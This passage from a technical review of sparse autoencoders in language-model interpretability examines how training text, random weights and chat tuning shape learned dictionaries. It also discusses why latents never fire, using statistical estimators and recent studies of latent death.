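By contrast, with 25 or 50 million activations, reconstruction was close to that of the largest run, and with 5 million it was only modestly worse. An SAE can therefore learn to reproduce a layer's activity well before its individual latents settle. If one SAE were trained on 50 million tokens of legal text and another on 500 million tokens of web text, a low overlap between their latents could come largely from the difference in the amount of text.

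The figures are very low partly because of the 0.7 cutoff. With 5 million activations, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the latents in the SAE that keeps the largest activations, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. Some of these partners were recognisably related and others were not. In an SAE of the other type, a latent for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

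The experiment did not include a second run on all 500 million activations, so it is unclear how high the overlap could have been. The runs seem to have started from the same initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights were unrelated. With different seeds, the overlap would probably have been even lower.

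Training length may also explain part of the rise. Ghosh and colleagues say they fixed the number of training steps, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. Five million activations would then provide about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000. These descriptions seem to conflict, so the study may not fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of more training.

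An SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will provably find the same latents, eventually, as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. Both runs must minimise the same expected loss, each sample must be large enough to estimate that loss well, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. Experiments with different random seeds suggest that at least one of the last two conditions fails in practice. With two different corpora, the first condition also fails, because the expected loss is averaged over different text. More data should then bring each dictionary closer to what is best for its own corpus, and there is no reason to expect the two dictionaries to become the same.

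Dictionaries also differ depending on which activations are sampled from a corpus. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples built by repeatedly adding an activation far from those already chosen. This gives unusual activations more weight, much as an experimenter might choose stimuli to be as varied as possible. With 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, the average length of the chosen vectors was 29% greater than in the full stream. The resulting SAEs reconstructed ordinary activations less well, but in 79% of comparisons a language model's descriptions of their latents scored higher. How often an activation appears in the varied sample also no longer reflects how often it occurs in text.

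### Different latents in the same region

A dictionary may still capture what a latent in another dictionary represents, even if it has no matching latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, taken together, covered nearly the same part of activation space in every run. The directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one SAE summarised those of another almost as well. The unstable latents also spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a soft count of the dimensions a set of directions spans, was 59–65% of the layer's size, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

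Suppose 20 features all lie in one plane. Any two nonparallel directions in the plane are enough to describe every point in it, so an SAE can choose its latents there in many ways. Two runs may therefore both cover the whole plane but have no closely matching latents. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a case like this with 80 features spread over a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds repeatedly found nearly all of the 80, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

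Comparisons between corpora would be more informative if they checked whether the latents unique to the chat dictionary lie in directions that the web dictionary's latents also span. If they do, the two dictionaries may be dividing the same region differently. If they don't, the chat text has probably revealed directions that the web text rarely used. A linear dimension count could detect only the second case, so the list of latents can change a great deal while the dimensionality hardly changes. But a wide dictionary usually spans every direction in the layer, so the test only works on selected groups of latents or on the few directions that matter most to each group.

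The unstable latents also matter less. They fired on about 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. A count of unmatched latents therefore tends to exaggerate how differently two dictionaries describe the model's activity.

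When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%.

### What the text contributes without a trained model

A language model's activations depend on the words in its input, even before training. Part of the difference between dictionaries trained on different corpora could therefore come from the text alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what features SAEs learn from untrained models. They randomized the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained SAEs on the models' activations for 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

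A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given text with certain words marked and had to judge, from a latent's description, whether the latent fired on those words. Scores on this task were similar for random and trained networks in the larger models, but clearly higher for the trained network in the smallest.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so "cat" had no consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance. The descriptions of the random networks' latents therefore reflected a real regularity in the input, which is that the same word always enters the network as the same vector. A random network preserves much of that regularity, and an SAE can find it.

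The dictionaries did differ, though. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of words, as expected if they represented something more abstract than a particular word. In the random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. Dictionary size may help explain why the random models' dictionaries still scored well. With 64 latents for each unit, the SAE for the largest Pythia model had about 262,000 latents, enough for several per token in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000. The SAE for the smallest model had only about 33,000, fewer than one per token.

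If one SAE were trained on chemistry papers and another on recipes, both using activations from a network with random weights, the first would probably have a latent for "benzene" and the second a latent for "butter". The dictionaries would differ as an interpretability researcher might expect, even though the network had learned no chemistry or cooking. A comparison of corpora should therefore include a random version of the network. Only differences that don't appear in the random version need to be explained by what the model has learned.

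This problem may be worse for language than for other inputs. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that words are often both rare and meaningful, so an SAE that picks out rare patterns easily picks out meaningful ones too. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to a rare pattern in the input.

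Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can help reveal problems that latent descriptions miss. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of latents that recurred across seeds collapsed, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly. So the text was enough to produce latents that looked meaningful, even though they weren't consistent across seeds.

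### One dictionary for two models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) make the opposite comparison in *Feature Drift*, keeping the dictionary fixed and changing the model. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied each SAE, without further training, to the chat version of the same model.

Switching from web text to chat logs in the base model raised the unexplained variance by about five percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another two or three. Changing the text therefore had roughly twice the effect of changing the model, which fits the earlier result for the refusal direction. The size of the text effect also agrees with the earlier experiment, in which the web SAE's unexplained variance rose from 19.2% on web text to 24.6% on chat logs.

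The split might depend on the order of the two changes, because Galichin and colleagues did not report results for the chat model on web text. SAEs trained on the chat models and chat logs did even better, despite having a quarter as much training text.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with hardly any loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues suggest that the base versions were already trained on many conversations, which could explain why the base and chat models are so similar. It is less clear why an SAE trained only on web text works so well on chat logs, unless Qwen2.5 represents the two kinds of text in unusually similar ways.

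The same dictionary can describe two models and still show large differences between them. Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through each pair of models and selected the tokens on which the activations differed most, which were 13–17% of the total for the typical model. On these tokens, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE allowed 100 active latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

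They conclude that tuning a model for conversation mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. The SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations well, so the low overlap can't simply be due to a failure to represent those activations. But an SAE that keeps the 100 largest activations can swap many weak latents when the input changes a little. Separating drift from this swapping would require measuring how many latents change when the base model's activations are shifted as far as chat tuning shifts them, but in a random direction.

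A dictionary trained on web text can miss most of a chat model's refusal direction. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 latents that distinguished harmful from harmless requests most strongly in the chat model. The best combination of these had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which accounts for only about a quarter of its squared length. The 64 latents picked in the base model reached 0.34, and only five latents were on both lists. The web dictionary therefore contained some relevant latents, but they fired differently after the tuning. Galichin and colleagues had also trained an SAE on the chat model and chat logs for this layer but did not use it in the refusal test, so it is unclear whether chat text would have supplied more of the missing part, as it did in the smaller Qwen model.

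## What does it mean when a feature never fires on the sample?

Some of a dictionary's latents never fire on the text researchers test it on. Researchers usually treat these dead latents as wasted space, but a latent can be silent for four quite different reasons:

- Training failed for this latent, so it doesn't represent anything.
- It represents a rare feature, and the sample was too small to include one.
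- It represents a feature of text that the sample left out, such as Arabic or source code.
- No text can activate it, because the language model never produces the activations it would respond to.

Rare features, unsampled features, and failed latents all look the same in the data because each fires zero times. Rare and unsampled features belong to the model, so a count that omits them is too low, whereas a failed latent provides no information about the model.

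### What a count of zero shows

If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, the probability that it never fires in a sample of n independent tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a latent never fires on 10 million independent tokens, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 10 million. We can't conclude that the rate is zero, because a latent with a true rate of 1 in 10 million has a 37% chance of never firing on such a sample.

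The 95% confidence applies to a single latent. If a million latents each fired on an average of 3 in 10 million tokens, about 50,000 of them would never fire in a sample of 10 million. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 22 million dead latents. An upper bound on the firing rate that holds for all of them at once with 95% confidence is about 2 in a million, nearly seven times the bound for a single latent.

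Tokens are not independent either, because those in the same document tend to share a topic. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a chess feature fires about 100 times in any document about chess. We then have 10,000 chances to find the feature instead of 10 million. If it never fires, we can infer that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents contain it, so it could still fire on up to 3 in 100,000 tokens. The bound is proportional to the average number of firings in a document that contains the feature. Taking one token from each of 10 million documents would restore the original bound.

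The bound also holds only for the corpus that the researchers sampled. If 0.1% of its tokens are medical, a sample of 10 million contains about 10,000 medical tokens. A latent that never fires on the sample could still fire on up to about 3 in 10,000 medical tokens, which would be a substantial rate in a hospital's records. If the corpus contains no Arabic text, the sample gives no bound on how often the latent fires on Arabic.

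### How many features does a sample reveal?

The same formula gives a discovery curve, the number of features that have appeared at least once after n tokens. Each feature appears with probability 1 − e^(−np), and adding these probabilities gives the expected number. For the earlier example of a million features, where the i-th most common occurs on a fraction 0.1/i of tokens, the results are:

| Tokens sampled | Features seen at least once |
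|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,300 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 277,000 |
| 10 million | 852,000 |
| 100 million | all but about 4 |

In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 148,000 features never fire, although all of them are real and fire at least once per 10 million tokens on average. The example assumes that only about 1.4 features are active on a typical token, which is a low number. If 50 were active and the relative frequencies stayed the same, the researchers would need about a thirty-fifth of the text to see as many features.

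The curve flattens only when the sample is large enough to contain the rarest features. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) makes the same point about vocabularies. Any system is finite, so the number of distinct words must eventually stop growing, but samples are almost always too small for researchers to observe this.

A coarser count can level off much sooner. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a dictionary with no preset width, which divides activation space into regions and adds new ones until the text stops producing them. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this gave 89 regions for chat, 54 for mathematics and 42 for code. In layer 4 the counts were much closer, at 58, 50 and 44. The same network gave different totals for different text even when sampling continued until the count stopped rising.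 But the counts depend on how large a region may be and on the stopping rule. The paper used a short stopping rule and did not measure how much further the dictionaries would grow under a longer one.

### Estimating what the sample missed

Ecologists have long faced the problem of working out how many species a sample missed, and linguists have faced the same problem with words. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces it to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The main clue is the number of species seen only once or twice. If many species have turned up just once, probably many more haven't turned up yet.

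The Good–Turing estimator, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how many new items will appear on the next token as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of items seen exactly once in the first n tokens. This works because a rare item with rate p has a probability of about np × e^(−np) of appearing exactly once in n tokens. The probability that it is absent from those tokens and then appears on the next one is p × e^(−np), which is smaller by a factor of n. In the worked example, about 182,000 features have appeared exactly once after a million tokens, so the estimator predicts 0.18 new features on the next token on average, which is correct.

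The original Good-Turing estimator assumes that each observation belongs to one species, but a token can activate many latents. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that an estimator of the same form works when each observation can have several features. Raw frequencies assign every unseen item a rate of zero. Good-Turing estimates improve on them most for rare items, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

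Predicting a larger sample takes more of the counts. If fᵣ is the number of items seen exactly r times, then a further sample t times as large should reveal

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

new items. For another million tokens in the example, t is 1 and the sum is 182,000 − 45,000 + 17,000 − 8,000 + …, which approaches the correct value of 148,000. For nine million more tokens, the first two terms are already 1.6 million and 3.7 million, and small errors in the counts would swamp the answer. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted reduced the weight of the later terms to control this. They treated Shakespeare's known works as a sample of his vocabulary and concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in them.

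Anne Chao's 1984 estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of unseen items:

unseen items ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

After a million tokens in the example, the bound is about 367,000, while the true number is 723,000. After 10 million tokens, the bound is 131,000 and the true number is 148,000. The bound is loose when many items are much rarer than those seen once or twice, because such items add almost nothing to either count.

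All these methods need independent draws from one fixed population and reliable counts of the rarest items. Tokens from text about a single topic aren't independent. If a chess feature fires 100 times per chess document, its count goes from zero to 100 and is never exactly one, which makes both f₁ and the estimate of unseen features too low. Counting documents instead of tokens would help. Weak, accidental firings make both too high by adding latents to f₁ that don't represent rare features.

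Researchers choose an SAE's width, so they already know how many of its latents are silent on a sample. They could instead use the estimators to gauge how many of the silent latents would eventually fire. Suppose 10,000 latents are silent on 10 million tokens, 600 fire once and 300 fire twice. By Chao's formula, at least 600²/(2 × 300) = 600 of the silent latents should fire on enough text of the same kind. The other 9,400 might be much rarer or might never fire.

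There seems to be no published study that applies these estimators to SAE latents. The nearest application is *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses Efron and Thisted's method to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet produced in answer to repeated queries. Gerasimov and colleagues use a similar design to check how often a latent reappears across random seeds, much as ecologists mark animals and count how many they recapture. But they sample training runs, not tokens, so their results provide no information about latents that fire only on different text.

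### How many latents are dead?

What it means when a latent never fires depends on how much text is in the sample. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire on 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of the latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

Some of these latents may have represented rare concepts. A latent for a concept at the largest SAE's frequency threshold, about one mention in 12 million tokens, would have a 43% chance of never firing on the test sample.

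Training was probably the larger problem, however. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the same 10-million-token definition and found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. With two changes to training, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. They initialized each latent's encoder vector to point the same way as its decoder vector, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Rare features can't explain a share of dead latents that drops this much when training changes. This SAE was also trained on 40 billion tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have appeared about 4,000 times.

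The shares of inactive latents are hard to compare because papers define them differently. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, counts a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire in only 100,000 tokens, and treats about 10% inactive as satisfactory. It acknowledges that these inactive latents include both extremely rare features and possible training failures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1, a test that uses no text.

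A latent that fires occasionally does not necessarily represent a rare feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data and finds that many latents that are silent on a million samples do fire, but far less than once per million samples on average. It interprets these latents as a sign that training got stuck in a poor solution. Sampling more text would therefore show that some latents are not dead, but not that they represent anything.

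### Why latents die in training

A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Small changes to its weights don't change the loss, so training doesn't adjust it, and it can stay dead indefinitely. Recent work offers several explanations for how latents die.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, find that many latents are dead before training starts. With the same settings, SAEs had almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In some models, a few units have large values that hardly change between inputs. Suppose one unit is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a latent's random starting weight for that unit is −0.01, the unit contributes about −10 to the latent's input. The other units are too small to offset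 this, so the latent never fires. If the weight is +0.01, the latent fires on every input.

The severity depends on γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it. A latent is dead at the start if its constant input is more negative than the largest upward fluctuation among N samples. For random starting weights, the share of such latents is

Φ(−C/γ)

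where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is the size, in standard deviations, of the largest fluctuation one expects in N samples. For 100,000 samples, C is about 4.26. At γ = 8, roughly the value for one layer of the protein model ESM3, the formula gives 30% dead. With 10 million samples, C rises only to 5.2 and the share falls to 26%. In the discovery curve, by contrast, the same hundredfold increase cuts the share of unseen features from 95% to 15%. A dead share that barely moves as the sample grows therefore points away from rare features, at least from those within reach of the larger sample.

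Across 454 model-layer combinations, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that this mechanism left dead at the start of training. The SAE can recover by learning the average activation as a bias, but this is slow when the average is large. In simulations with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps. Subtracting the average before training fixes this, and for AlphaFold3 it cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents for every language model they tried, so this explanation matters more for biology and vision than for text.

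Low dimensionality in the activations is another cause of features that never fire. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, studied the output of attention layers, which move information between tokens. The effective rank of these outputs, a soft count of their dimensions, was about 60% of the number of units, compared with about 90% for the other activations they examined. Among the Llama Scope SAEs, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

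If a latent's random starting direction lies mostly outside the directions that the activations use, its input is weak. In an SAE that keeps only the K largest activations, such a latent can fail to make the top K on every input, so it never fires. Wang and colleagues therefore placed all the starting directions inside the subspace where most of the activity lies, and used an optimiser that does not update a latent's weights when it has not fired. In an SAE with 1 million latents for Llama 3.1 8B, this combination reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. They describe the exact causal mechanism as unresolved. They also mention that activations on some narrow datasets have low effective rank, so a narrow corpus might increase the number of dead latents and reduce the number of features available to learn.

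Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute latents that never fire to the sparsity penalty. When two latents have nearly the same direction, the optimal code uses whichever fits slightly better, so a tiny change in the activation can switch the code from one to the other. A single-layer encoder can't easily reproduce such abrupt switches, and some latents end up never firing, which they call feature starvation. They add a penalty on squared activations, which favors spreading activation across similar latents, and adjust the sparsity penalty for each latent according to how active it has been.

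The results are mixed. In Pythia 70M with about 32 active latents per token, the method left 1.3% of latents dead, compared with 13.9% for an SAE that keeps the 32 largest activations. With about 16 active latents, it raised the share of dead latents from 2.3% to 6.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B with about 128 active latents, it lowered the share from 80% to 39%, but explained variance also fell, from 66% to 47%. The SAEs in the comparison had no auxiliary loss, so 80% is not typical of current practice. It is unclear which part of the method helps. According to the paper, the adjusted penalty holds back very active latents, but the formula penalizes them less than inactive ones.

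Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some latents in the Llama dictionary never fired because training was too short to learn very specialised features. But in their artificial data, 16 of 1,024 directions were active in each sample, so each direction occurred in about 1.6% of samples on average and none should have been hard to find. When the directions were very similar, the new method still left 41% of latents dead, about as many as in Llama. Rare features may explain part of the Llama figure, but a similar share of latents can die without them.

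In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) define a latent's alignment score as the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors. If an SAE had one latent and one activation vector to reconstruct, a perfect reconstruction would require a score of exactly 1. In ordinary SAEs, the scores form two groups, one well aligned and one near zero, and Brzozowski and Chung consider the latents near zero to be artefacts. Forcing every score to equal 1 during training reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero in SAEs with 4,096 latents for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

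### Reviving latents changes the count, not the model

The language model's weights stay fixed while researchers train an SAE on its activations, so a better training method can change the number of working latents without changing the number of features the model has. In a medical search example from *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), an SAE with 9,216 latents had on average 2,713 that did not fire on any text in the training corpus or any training query. Adding the auxiliary loss reduced this to 38. The number of working latents rose by 41%, while the text and the network stayed the same.

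Other changes to training have also raised the number of working latents:

| Change to the SAE's training | Network | Dead before | Dead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start inside the active subspace, with a different optimiser (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs | 87% | under 1% |
| Penalty on squared activations, adjusted sparsity penalty (Chaudhry and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | 80% | 39% |
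| Alignment score fixed at 1 (Brzozowski and Chung) | Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B | about 20% | near zero |

In the first row, the number of working latents rises from about 130,000 to more than 990,000 because the researchers trained the SAE with different starting directions and a different optimiser. The layer itself did not change, so the number of working latents is not the number of features in the layer.

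Revived latents may also add very little. Wang and colleagues found that, in very large dictionaries, using the auxiliary loss left fewer dead latents than relying on their starting directions alone, but gave worse reconstruction. Many of the revived latents apparently contributed almost nothing.

In other cases, reviving dead latents uncovers real features. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent in SAEs trained on ESM3, a protein model. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents matched 73, while one with 2,048 latents matched 100 when they subtracted the average activation first. ESM3 already represented the additional concepts, but the first SAE missed them because of how it was trained. So if a large share of an SAE's latents are dead, that is a good reason to doubt that a feature missing from the SAE is also missing from the model. Even if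 few are dead, the number of latents can't be treated as a count of the model's features.

### Silent neurons in the model itself

Dead units also occur outside SAEs. Voita and colleagues (2023) reported that some neurons in Meta's OPT language models never activated on a large and varied corpus. These neurons are part of the language model, so their inactivity can't be an artefact of a dictionary trained afterwards.

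Most of the other explanations still apply. The neuron may respond to something rare or to text outside the corpus. It may also have died while the language model was training, as a latent can during SAE training, because a rectifier that always outputs zero passes back no gradient. Unlike a dead latent, which reflects only the SAE, a dead neuron is a property of the language model itself. If a neuron outputs zero on every token in the corpus, researchers could delete it without changing any of the model's answers on that corpus, but deleting it might change answers on other kinds of text.

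### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test is to run the model on more text from the same corpus. A latent that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens has only a 0.005% chance of never firing on 100 million independent tokens. If a latent still never fires, either its rate is much lower than that, the corpus lacks the kind of text that activates it, or no text activates it.

A latent may never fire because the sample contains the wrong kind of text. Running it on a second corpus can check for this, and that corpus should differ from the first in language, format and subject. The type of input can matter too, since a latent that responded only to images would look dead on any amount of text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of the bridge.

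When researchers can guess what a latent represents, testing it on text about that topic is more efficient than sampling more ordinary text. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the corpus, 10 million tokens about it contain as much relevant material as 10 billion ordinary tokens. A silent latent has no example texts to base a guess on, but researchers can look at the output words its decoder vector promotes or the passages that bring it closest to firing. If the latent then fires reliably on one subject, it was rare or unsampled, but if it fires on a few unrelated fragments, it is more likely to be an artefact, like the barely active latents in *SynthSAEBench*.

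Researchers can also search for an input that activates the latent by changing the tokens step by step to bring it closer to firing. A successful search shows that the model can produce an activation that makes the latent fire, although the text may be gibberish that nobody would write. A failed search is weaker evidence that the latent can't fire, because there are too many possible texts to try them all.

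Sometimes the weights alone are enough to show that a latent can never fire. If the SAE's inputs all have length 1, as they do in the OpenAI study, a latent's input before the rectifier can't exceed the length of its encoder vector plus its bias. The latent can therefore never fire if its bias is negative and larger in magnitude than that length. Most dead latents probably can't be ruled out this way, because the check allows for every vector of length 1 and the model produces only some of them.

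The alignment score can also be computed without text. Its correlation with how well a latent reappears in another SAE was 0.65, so it is useful evidence but can't establish whether any single latent will reappear. The score is uninformative after aligned training, because every latent then scores 1.

| Cause of the silence | More of the same text | Targeted text or a second corpus | Optimised input |
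|---|---|---|---|
| Failed training | usually silent | silent, or fires on unrelated fragments | may fire, without a clear theme |
| Rare feature | fires eventually | fires often on its subject | fires |
| Text not sampled | silent | fires if the corpus includes that text | fires |
| No input can activate it | silent | silent | silent |

When a latent is silent because training failed, there is often also no possible input that would activate it, as with the latents that Simon and colleagues found dead from the start. Retraining can help distinguish these latents from ones that represent rare features. If a different initialization or an auxiliary loss makes most of the silent latents fire on the same text, the sample did not cause their silence.
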